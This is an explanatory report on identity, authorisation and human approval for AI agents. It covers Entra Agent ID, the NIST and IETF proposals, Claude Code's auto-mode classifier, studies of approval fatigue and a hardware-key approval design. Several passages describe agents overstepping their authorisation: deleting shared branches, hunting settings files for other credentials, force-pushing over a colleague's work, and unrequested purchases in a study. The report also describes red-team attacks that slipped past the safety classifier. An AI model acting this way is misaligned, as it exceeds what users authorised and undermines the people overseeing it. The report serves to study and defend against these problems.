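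The sponsor is the most distinctive part of the design, because many service accounts still exist when no one remembers what they are for. If Ben leaves the company, Entra transfers his sponsorship to his manager. Administrators can also require sponsors to reconfirm periodically that an agent is still needed. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether an agent must have a sponsor. One guide requires at least one, another says an agent identity "can have" one, and Microsoft's governance overview says a company can assign sponsors after it creates the agent.

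A sponsor can also be a group, in which case no single person may feel responsible. If Entra fills the group automatically, for instance with everyone in the finance department, a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Someone who leaves the department might therefore remain a sponsor for up to a day.

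Semperis, which sells security software for Microsoft directories, notes that a sponsor can disable or delete an agent but can't re-enable it. This deliberate limit means Ben can stop the expense agent on a suspicion, but someone with more technical authority has to decide whether it is safe to restart. For a bigger problem, the blueprint's publisher can disable the blueprint in all tenants. This stops every agent that depends on it, including agents at other companies if the blueprint belongs to a vendor's product.

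### A flaw in the administrator role

Microsoft built agent identities on service principals, the accounts that Entra already used for ordinary applications. It also created a role, Agent ID Administrator, that was supposed to manage only agents. In early 2026 the identity security company Silverfort discovered that people with this role could also take over service principals unrelated to agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* explains that they could make themselves owners of such an account, add a credential to it and then sign in as that application. If the application had high privileges, this could give them control of the whole tenant.

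Silverfort reported the flaw to Microsoft on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it in all its clouds by 9 April, according to *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The role can no longer manage ownership of service principals that do not belong to agents. ThaiCERT advises companies to search their audit logs for suspicious ownership changes and for new secrets on privileged accounts.

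An attacker first needed an account with the administrator role, so an outsider could not have used the flaw directly. But companies might have assigned the role fairly freely, because it was supposed to cover only agents. A directory that holds agents alongside everything else is convenient to manage, but a mistake in its agent features can expose unrelated systems.

### NIST's five areas

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, provide a list of requirements that Microsoft did not write. Their concept paper comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. It proposes such a project for agents and names five areas of interest:

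- Identification: access systems should be able to tell agents from people and manage agents with different degrees of autonomy.
- Authorisation: standards such as OAuth, together with access policies, should control what an agent may do.
- Access delegation: a system should link an agent to the particular user for whom it acts.
- Logging and transparency: logs should connect each action to the agent that took it and make the results visible.
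- Data flows: a system should track where prompts and other inputs came from, so that this can influence what the agent may do next.

Booth and colleagues restrict the project to agents inside organisations, where administrators have more control. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NCCoE has released a summary of them on an online hub and is still accepting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* describes what is missing, drawing on the comments and other discussions with the industry. Most of the problems are old ones, such as shared passwords, API keys that never expire and overly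 broad permissions. OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP already address many of these, if companies use them.

Other gaps have no settled solution. A company that serves consumers has little control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell an agent from a person, especially if the person has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless sign-in, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage. There may also be no standard for how often an agent should ask a person for approval, and engineers have not agreed on how to deploy agents that run on an employee's own computer.

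In a trade association's comment to NIST, Beaudet and Rufrano warn that a framework designed for companies may not suit consumers or governments. They want NIST to extend existing protocols instead of replacing them. A separate NIST request about agent security drew similar replies. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those that want agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed.

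### How Agent ID measures up

Agent ID is strongest on identification. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes filters that let an administrator separate sign-ins by agent identities, their user accounts and their blueprints from those that are "not agentic". But if an agent runs on Ana's laptop under her own login, its sign-ins would still appear as hers.

For authorisation, Entra uses OAuth and adds Conditional Access, which matches the approach Booth and colleagues have in mind. They also ask how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs if nobody can fully predict its actions, and Agent ID leaves that to the administrator. Priya can let the expense agent read its mailbox, but a simple scope won't limit it to genuine receipts. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program describe a permission in detail. A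 reader's comment on the NIST post raises the harder problem that an agent may drift from its authorised task even when every identity and permission is valid at each step.

Delegation works well when the expense agent acts for Ana, because the token identifies both of them. When the agent acts for itself, the only people on record are its owner and its sponsor. Ben, the sponsor, can explain why the company has an expense agent, but he didn't ask it to reject a particular claim and may not know that it did. He is accountable for the agent, but it doesn't act on his behalf, so the sponsor field cannot substitute for a missing user.

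Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach mail, files and other data in Microsoft 365. Unlike the sign-in logs, its activity logs do not treat agents as a separate category. According to Microsoft, they record agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. To find out whether an agent deleted files through Graph, an investigator has to know to match the activity log entry with the sign-in logs.

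Agent ID does little to track data flows. The sign-in logs show when the expense agent obtained a token and for which service, but not which receipt led it to make a payment. The agent's identity and tokens do not contain that evidence either, though a customer may be able to collect some of it with other Microsoft products that monitor data.

### An invoice that crosses two company boundaries

Booth and colleagues' project would not extend beyond the organisation, but plenty of useful work does. Suppose Ana claims for three nights in a Lisbon hotel and the invoice looks odd. The expense agent asks an invoice-checking agent, which another company runs on Google's cloud, to verify it. The checking agent then asks the hotel chain's booking service whether Ana stayed there.

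In the best case, the checking company has set up its service so that Entra can issue tokens for it. At 14:00 the expense agent gets a token on Ana's behalf. The checking agent can verify the signature and learn which tenant issued the token, which agent is calling and for which user, and when the token expires. Entra can also mark the caller as an agent and identify its blueprint. Microsoft defines the fields for this, so the checking company must write software specifically to read them.

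The sponsor's name stays in the employer's directory. The checking company can infer that Entra's policies allowed the agent to have a token, but it can't see or assess those policies. It has to take the employer's word that somebody supervises the agent. If the employer instead pays for an account and uses an API key, the checking company learns even less, because the key identifies only the customer.

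More information is lost at the second boundary. The expense agent's token is valid only for the checking service, so the checking agent calls the hotel with a token that the hotel issued to the checking company. The hotel can verify that the checking company is calling, but the names of Ana and her employer appear only as text in the request, which the checking company could have got wrong or invented. The hotel has to take the checking company's word that a real employer asked and has a right to details of Ana's stay.

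Suppose Ben disables the expense agent at 14:05 because it has been checking invoices that nobody submitted. Entra stops issuing tokens to it, but Entra's access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes by default, so the checking company may accept the existing one until 15:30 unless someone warns it. If the checking agent has queued the hotel request, it can send the request the next morning with its own credentials, because the hotel's token doesn't depend on the expense agent.

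| Fact | In the employer's tenant | At the checking company | At the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent started the work | The expense agent and its blueprint | The expense agent, in a signed token | Only what the checking company writes |
| For whom | Ana | An identifier for Ana, in a signed token | Ana's name as unsigned text |
| Who is accountable for the agent | Ben, its sponsor | Not included | Not included |
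| Which policy allowed it | The full policy and any risk rating | Only the fact that Entra issued a token | The hotel's policy for the checking company |
| What happens when Ben disables it | No new tokens | The old token works until it expires | No effect |

Cross App Access or the Workload Authorization Grant could carry a verified identity across one of these boundaries if the receiving company trusts the issuer, but neither would carry Ben's decision to the hotel. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, says such failures occur because the mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain and few handovers.

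### One vendor or several

For a company that already runs on Microsoft's products, Agent ID is still much better than shared keys. An administrator can list the registered agents, see who sponsors each one and apply one policy to all of them. The expense agent's sponsor can block all its new tokens from one place, which is much quicker than removing Drift's API keys was. Some registration is also automatic. When a developer creates the first agent in a project on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, Foundry creates a default blueprint and agent identity. NIST argues that the secure path also has to be the easy path for consumers, and the same is probably true for busy developers.

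However, automatic registration can give several agents the same identity. When Microsoft introduced this feature in late 2025, all agents under development in one Foundry project shared a default identity, and an agent received its own only when somebody published it. An administrator therefore could not tell from the identity alone which unpublished agent had sent a request.

Unregistered agents are a bigger problem. An employee can download a coding agent and run it under her own account, as many developers prefer to do, and Entra's list will not include it. NIST notes that such local agents make a central register hard to maintain. A manager who sees forty agents on the list, each with a sponsor, may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the company has only forty.

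Large organisations may not have a single list either. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Even if every agency had a good vendor framework, someone would still have to connect those frameworks.

A company that adopts Agent ID also becomes more dependent on Microsoft. If Ana's employer moves the expense agent to Google's cloud, it can take the agent's code and prompts, but it has to recreate or replace the blueprint, the sponsorship, the access policies and the mailbox account. The old logs will refer to an identity that no longer matches the running agent. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, which could automate part of the move.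 It would not translate a Conditional Access policy into Google's rules or give a sponsor the same powers in Google's software.

Amazon and Google offer comparable services with different strengths. Amazon's AgentCore Identity gives each agent a workload identity and keeps the OAuth tokens and API keys for outside services in a vault. It works with other companies' identity providers, including Entra, so employees can keep their existing sign-in. Google gives agents on its Agent Engine service SPIFFE identities and can bind their access tokens to a certificate. Microsoft pays more attention to the agent's place in the organisation, giving it a sponsor and, if needed, a mailbox. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia entered the field in September 2026 with a platform that combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware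 monitoring. With a certificate-bound token, the checking agent on Google's cloud might have a stronger credential than the expense agent, but this would help the hotel only if it had agreed to accept Google's identities.

It seems sensible for companies to use the framework of whichever platform runs most of their agents, and to search separately for unregistered agents. A contract between two companies can cover some of what the tokens leave out, such as the duty to name a responsible person and to stop queued work on request. Such contracts are manageable with a few regular partners, but they won't work for an agent that finds a new service on its own and starts using it within seconds.

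### The IETF's AUDIT proposal

Some engineers want to make these chains traceable afterwards, even if no single vendor controls them. They presented their plan at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, in a "birds of a feather" session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). The IETF uses these sessions to discuss whether a topic deserves a working group. It had declined an earlier request for such a session in July.

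Kühlewind (2026) describes the plan in that request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Existing logs and authorisation systems each record one part of what happened, but companies have no common way to connect the user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions. The group wants to define an architecture, a shared format for audit records and a way to pass audit information along with each request. This information could go in a header on ordinary web requests and perhaps in OAuth tokens. One of the three people behind the AUDIT request works at Microsoft.

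In the hotel example, the expense agent could attach a reference to its request, and the checking agent could pass the same reference to the hotel. Each company would write a record with that reference. If Ana later complained that the hotel had disclosed her stay, an investigator could put the three records in order and see whether the request to the hotel came before or after Ben disabled the agent. The records would not have prevented the disclosure, and they would be incomplete if the checking company dropped the reference or logged nothing.

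An investigator may also have reason to doubt a company's own records. IETF's *EP Architecture* (2026), a separate individual draft, considers disputes that arise months after an action affected a third party. It points out that a log controlled by one operator is not independent evidence against that operator if the operator is dishonest or no longer available. The AUDIT group's answer, in IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), includes transparency receipts. A company would submit each record to a separate service and get back a signed receipt, so that it could not later change the record without detection. A receipt would show that the checking company had recorded a request from Ana's employer, but not that the record was true when the company wrote it.

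Better tracing could also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Flanagan (2026), who attended the November meeting, worries in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that shared identifiers will let services connect a person's activities across different parts of their life. An agent's instructions can reveal things that a browsing history doesn't, such as a medical condition or a job interview that the person's current employer doesn't know about. Flanagan adds that a service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. The hotel needs some proof that Ana or her employer is allowed to ask about the booking, but it doesn't need to know that her expense claim looked suspicious.

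## Permission prompts in Claude Code and what people catch

Entra can record which agent deleted a file and who sponsors that agent, but not whether anyone agreed to the deletion. Many agents address this by prompting their user for approval before they act. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

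Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a developer's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. When auto mode launched in March 2026, the default was still to ask before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose Priya, who develops the expense agent, asks Claude Code to fix a bug. It might ask permission to edit a file, run the tests, install a library and run the tests again. A large task can produce dozens of these prompts, so Priya cannot leave her desk while it runs.

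In auto mode, a second language model decides instead. Auto mode began as a preview for one type of business account. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can switch back to approving each action, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

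### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the second model a classifier, because it sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. It allows the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the project, where version control lets the user review the changes. Rules that the user or the company has written to block an action, or to always ask about it, also take effect here.
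2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons step by step. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, this second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.
4. If the classifier still objects, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

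The second look also lets through some actions that the quick check would have caught. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. The quick check missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get a command approved, and a hidden instruction on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected prompt injection.

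The classifier must judge whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action helps with the task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, the agent failed to log in to a service and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Such a token might well have worked, as Drift's tokens did for the thief, but nobody had given the agent permission to use it for this task.

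Auto mode returns the decision to Priya if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. It also asks her when one of her rules requires it, and the agent may ask her for permission after a block. When a script runs without a user, Claude Code stops it instead of asking. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server. Priya would have to leave auto mode or run such a command herself.

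### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the August change with data on how people use the prompts. Users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. By June, 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

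If nearly all the commands are harmless, an attentive reader would approve nearly all of them, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore paid a research vendor to run an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

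The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed six that testers stopped. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, a decline security researchers call approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

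The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among routine ones. It is weaker evidence of how often developers do so at work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than Priya would be with her company's database, but knowing they were under evaluation may have had the opposite effect. The decline over a session might also partly reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach more of the later prompts. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous prompt.

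The inserted dangerous commands may have been easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes. The classifier compares actions with what the user asked for, and an inserted command probably has little to do with the user's task. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases, which arose from the agent's attempts to help. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

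Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, paid for the study, and published the figures to support a change that makes the product more convenient. It says business users in auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). It doesn't name the vendor or the commands, so nobody else can repeat the test. But Anthropic also published the 17% miss rate, and it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

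Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing than the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

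Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research wrote artificial attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains this result more than the classifier does.

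### Independent studies of approval

Better prompts can help people notice a problem, at least when they expect one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

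Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made twelve decisions, six about unsafe requests and six about legitimate ones. That gave 960 decisions in total:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
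| Details, the user's original limits and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the interfaces became more detailed. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious. That probably helps explain why they refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest interface, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

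Users may also approve an action that a model was right to flag. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action themselves stopped 59.6% of this overreach. In a second group, a model allowed the routine actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in this group still approved the overreach 46% of the time.

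A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They stopped only 97 of 245 cases, or 39.6%, mainly because they chose "ask" for most rules and then approved the requests. Some participants may have wanted the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. The result still matters for auto mode, because Priya may simply approve an action that auto mode returns to her after the classifier has objected to it.

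Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved prompts for at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who knew of none. Code review would not catch the consequences of every such approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without changing any code.

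*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents and files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Six reports had both problems. One prompt asked to run a setup script with a routine-looking name, but the harmful code was inside the script, so reading the prompt carefully would not have revealed the danger. These reports cannot show how often prompts work, because few people file a report when they refuse a bad command and nothing happens.

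### If one action in a thousand is harmful

Approval is difficult when harmful actions are rare, even for someone who is trying. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A person who reviews every action reads 1,000 prompts, on average, for each harmful one. At 16.3 seconds per prompt, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for the plainest interface, that takes about four and a half hours.

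The number of harmful actions that get through depends on the catch rate:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful actions that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 95 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 86 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 17% | 83 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, plainest interface | 45.0% | 55 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, most helpful interface | 75.8% | 24 |
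| Classifier on 52 real cases | 83% | 17 |
| Classifier on the testers' commands | 89% | 11 |

If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people caught 13.6% of the unsafe ones, they would read about 7,350 prompts for each harmful action they stopped. The volunteers' catch rates would probably be lower under those conditions than when one request in two was unsafe.

False alarms also matter. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, it blocks about 400 of them along with 83 to 89 harmful ones, so more than four in five of its blocks are false alarms. This is tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to continue, but a developer who investigates several blocks and finds nothing wrong may start to overrule the classifier. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the most helpful interface refused about 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate they would refuse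 roughly 14,000 harmless actions here, and the agent would get little done.

A classifier may also lead people to use agents more. It lets through 11% of harmful actions, while the testers let through 86.4%, so agents would have to take almost eight times as many actions for the same number of harmful ones to get through. That is possible if developers leave several agents running overnight. The classifier also compares much less favourably with a team that already reads each command carefully, and Anthropic concedes that such a team might become less safe by switching to auto mode.

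### Fewer prompts, plans and sandboxes

One response is to prompt people less often and tell them more. The 5% catch rate after 50 prompts suggests that fewer prompts would help, but Yan's results suggest that this is not enough by itself. The group with the screening model saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and did not stop more overreach. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day.

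For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that a prompt make clear whether the user can undo the action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. For example, if Priya approved her last fifty prompts out of fatigue, a tool that learned from those clicks might approve similar actions automatically from then on.

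Another option is to have people approve plans instead of commands. Claude Code can research a task, write a plan and wait for approval before it edits anything. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. People evidently give more thought to plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger. Priya can read a plan to remove old test data and correct it before any work begins, but the plan may not show that the agent will later pick the wrong database. The individual actions still need to be checked, and Claude Code's plan screen lets users approve the plan and continue in auto mode.

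A sandbox restricts what a command can reach without relying on a person's attention or a model's judgement. If Priya's sandbox contains only the project's files and has no network access, a malicious library can't read passwords stored elsewhere on her computer or send data out. But many tasks need files or services outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, or failed to protect files inside it. Users who see repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox may turn it off altogether.

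Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that moves much of the review to the end. It holds the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, so a deletion isn't final until then. It also shows the agent what each command did. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because it can't undo the agent reading a password. It also can't reverse an email or a payment, so those still need a decision beforehand.

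It probably makes sense for a company to combine these methods. It can use a sandbox and fixed rules for limits it knows in advance, and a classifier for the many ordinary actions those limits don't cover. People can then review plans and the few actions that they can't reverse. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes how an organisation can configure the classifier with the code repositories and domains the organisation trusts. Rules that block an action outright apply before the classifier runs, so they hold even when the classifier would have wrongly allowed the action.

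### Who authorised the action

Suppose Priya tells Claude Code to clean up a pull request, and it force-pushes, which replaces the history on the shared server and erases a colleague's work. The classifier normally blocks such a force-push, but here it treats her request as permission. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

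Priya authorised the cleanup, but she didn't mention replacing the history. She may not have chosen auto mode either, since it is now the default and new users see only a notice about it. Her company's administrator left it on, and Anthropic wrote the rules that the classifier applied. None of them considered this command. In effect, Priya authorised a task and accepted, perhaps without thinking about it, that a model would decide which actions belonged to it.

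Wang and colleagues argue that this is not good enough, because a model can only infer what a person wants from an imprecise request. The conversation may also lack necessary information, such as whether a colleague is still using a branch. As evidence, they note that none of the 21 products they examined in April used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto mode's classifier does essentially that and is now the default in one of those products, so this part of the argument is much weaker. The point about missing information still holds, even for a better model.

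But a click is not necessarily better evidence of what a person wants. If Priya had approved the force push as her sixtieth prompt of the day, the record would show her consent, but she might not remember giving it. An approval is stronger evidence if the person had the information to judge the action and a realistic chance to refuse it.

The question becomes harder when Claude Code passes work to a second agent. The second agent receives the first one's instructions where a user's messages would normally appear, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the first agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with Priya's own words. The summariser that requested permission to delete tickets raised the same problem, except that here a model judges the limits instead of an authorisation server.

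If the agent uses Priya's credentials, the service that receives the force push gets the same request whether she read the command, clicked without reading, left the decision to the classifier or turned all the checks off. Her company can record which of these happened, along with the instruction she gave. For an action with serious consequences, the service's operator may want proof, beyond the company's record, that a particular person approved that exact action.

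## Human approval with a hardware key in the IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design

A click in the agent's own window is weak proof that a person approved an action, because the software that controls the window could produce the click. In March 2026 IBM, the identity service Auth0 and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, announced a design that moves the approval to a separate device. Agents would do routine work alone but need cryptographically verified approval for high-stakes actions, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next-gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026* (2026).

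Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, co-wrote the description of the design on Yubico's website. Kaul would require human approval for transfers above a set amount, payments to new business partners, access to highly sensitive documents, changes to critical production systems, and security measures that could take a system offline.

### A $500,000 transfer, step by step

Kaul's example is a request to approve a $500,000 transfer to "Vendor X". Suppose Ana's employer uses the design and Ben, in finance, approves large payments. The messages follow Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, defined before companies had agents of this kind. Their examples include a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer and a shopper who authorises a payment at a till by phone.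 The transfer would go like this:

1. An agent built on IBM's watsonx prepares the transfer. IBM's consent engine compares it with the employer's policy, finds that the amount is over the limit and starts an approval.
2. The agent's software authenticates itself to Auth0 and sends a request. The request names the permission it wants and identifies Ben, for instance by his email address. It can include a short text called the binding message. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* explains that it can also include structured details of the transaction, using Rich Authorization Requests.
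3. Auth0 checks the request and immediately returns a long random identifier for it, along with an expiry time and the minimum interval between the agent's checks for a result.
4. Auth0 notifies Ben on his own device, which shows the details of the transfer. He touches his YubiKey to authenticate, and approves or refuses.
5. Meanwhile, the agent's software keeps asking Auth0 for the result, quoting the identifier each time.
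6. Once Ben has approved, Auth0 answers the next check with an access token and an ID token. The identifier then stops working.
7. The agent's software sends the transfer to the payment service with the access token attached.

In the specification's example, the request expires after 120 seconds and the agent may check every two seconds, so it could check about 60 times. The server answers each check with a standard code, which can mean that Ben hasn't decided yet, that he has refused, or that the request has expired. The server can also tell the agent to slow down, which adds at least five seconds to the interval. To reduce traffic, the server can hold each check open for up to 30 seconds while it waits for Ben.

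CIBA has two alternatives to this polling. In ping mode the server notifies the agent's software that a result is ready, and the software collects it. In push mode the server delivers the tokens directly. The developer chooses one mode when registering the software. If Ben is in a meeting for those two minutes, the agent has to start again, although it can ask for a longer expiry time in its first request.

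Otsuka and colleagues think CIBA cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take. That would be a serious problem if Ben had to approve every action, but Kaul proposes requiring approval for only a few categories. The harder task is choosing those categories well, because the key does not protect against actions that the policy allows without approval.

### The binding message and the token

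The binding message links the two devices. A till and the shopper's phone might both display the code "W4SCT", so the shopper knows that the request on the phone belongs to this purchase. Fernandez and colleagues recommend a short text in plain characters that includes something random. The message isn't meant to describe the transaction.

This check works less well for an agent that runs unattended. Ben did not start the transfer and has no other screen in front of him, so he has nothing to compare the code with. CIBA's optional protection against unwanted requests has a similar problem. A user can have a secret code that the software must supply with each request, but the software must ask the user for it every time and is not allowed to store it. An unattended agent would therefore have to contact Ben for his secret code before it could send him an approval request.

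The token in step 6 could also allow transfers that Ben hasn't approved. In the specification's example, it is a bearer token that lasts two minutes and comes with a refresh token. If its scope were simply "payments.write", the agent could use it for a different transfer during those two minutes, and the refresh token might let it continue without asking Ben again. Auth0 can avoid this by issuing no refresh token and attaching the transfer details to the access token. The payment service then has to compare those details with the transfer it receives.

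CIBA also issues tokens for the person who authenticates, so the token would normally name Ben. If the agent prepared the transfer at Ana's request, the company needs another record to show that.

CIBA, Auth0's part of the design, is an established product that became generally available in May 2025 (Auth0, 2025). There is less evidence for the combined design. Kaul doesn't name a customer or report a test. Neither does Gliddon (2026) in *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security*, a news report that repeats the companies' claims. Auth0's documentation lists two ways to reach an approver, a push notification to its Guardian app and an email with a link, and doesn't mention security keys. The email link opens a browser, where Ben could presumably use a YubiKey, but Auth0 recommends push notifications because email is more vulnerable to phishing.

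### What a security key proves

A security key is a small device that holds private keys and signs with them without releasing them. It plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly to a phone. Ben's YubiKey would normally use Web Authentication (WebAuthn), the web standard behind passkeys. When he registers it with a service, the YubiKey creates a new key pair for that service and gives the service the public key.

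To authenticate Ben later, the service sends a challenge, usually a random value. His browser combines it with the address of the website and passes a hash of the result to the YubiKey. The YubiKey signs this hash together with some data of its own. An attacker can't reuse an old signature because the next challenge is different, and a signature that Ben makes on a fake website covers the wrong address.

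The YubiKey's own data includes two markers. One records that somebody was present, usually by touching the device, and the other records that the device verified its user with a PIN or a fingerprint. Anyone who picks up Ben's key can touch it, so the first marker alone doesn't support Kaul's claims that a tap shows the approver is physically present and ties the approval to "a specific verified identity". The service has to require the second marker as well. Even then, a colleague who has both the key and its PIN could approve the transfer as Ben.

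A security key can also provide attestation, much as a server's TPM does. During registration, it can send a statement signed with a key the manufacturer installed, along with a certificate from the manufacturer. The service can then confirm that Ben's new key pair is in a genuine YubiKey of a particular model. This lets the employer refuse passkeys that an employee can copy between devices through a cloud account.

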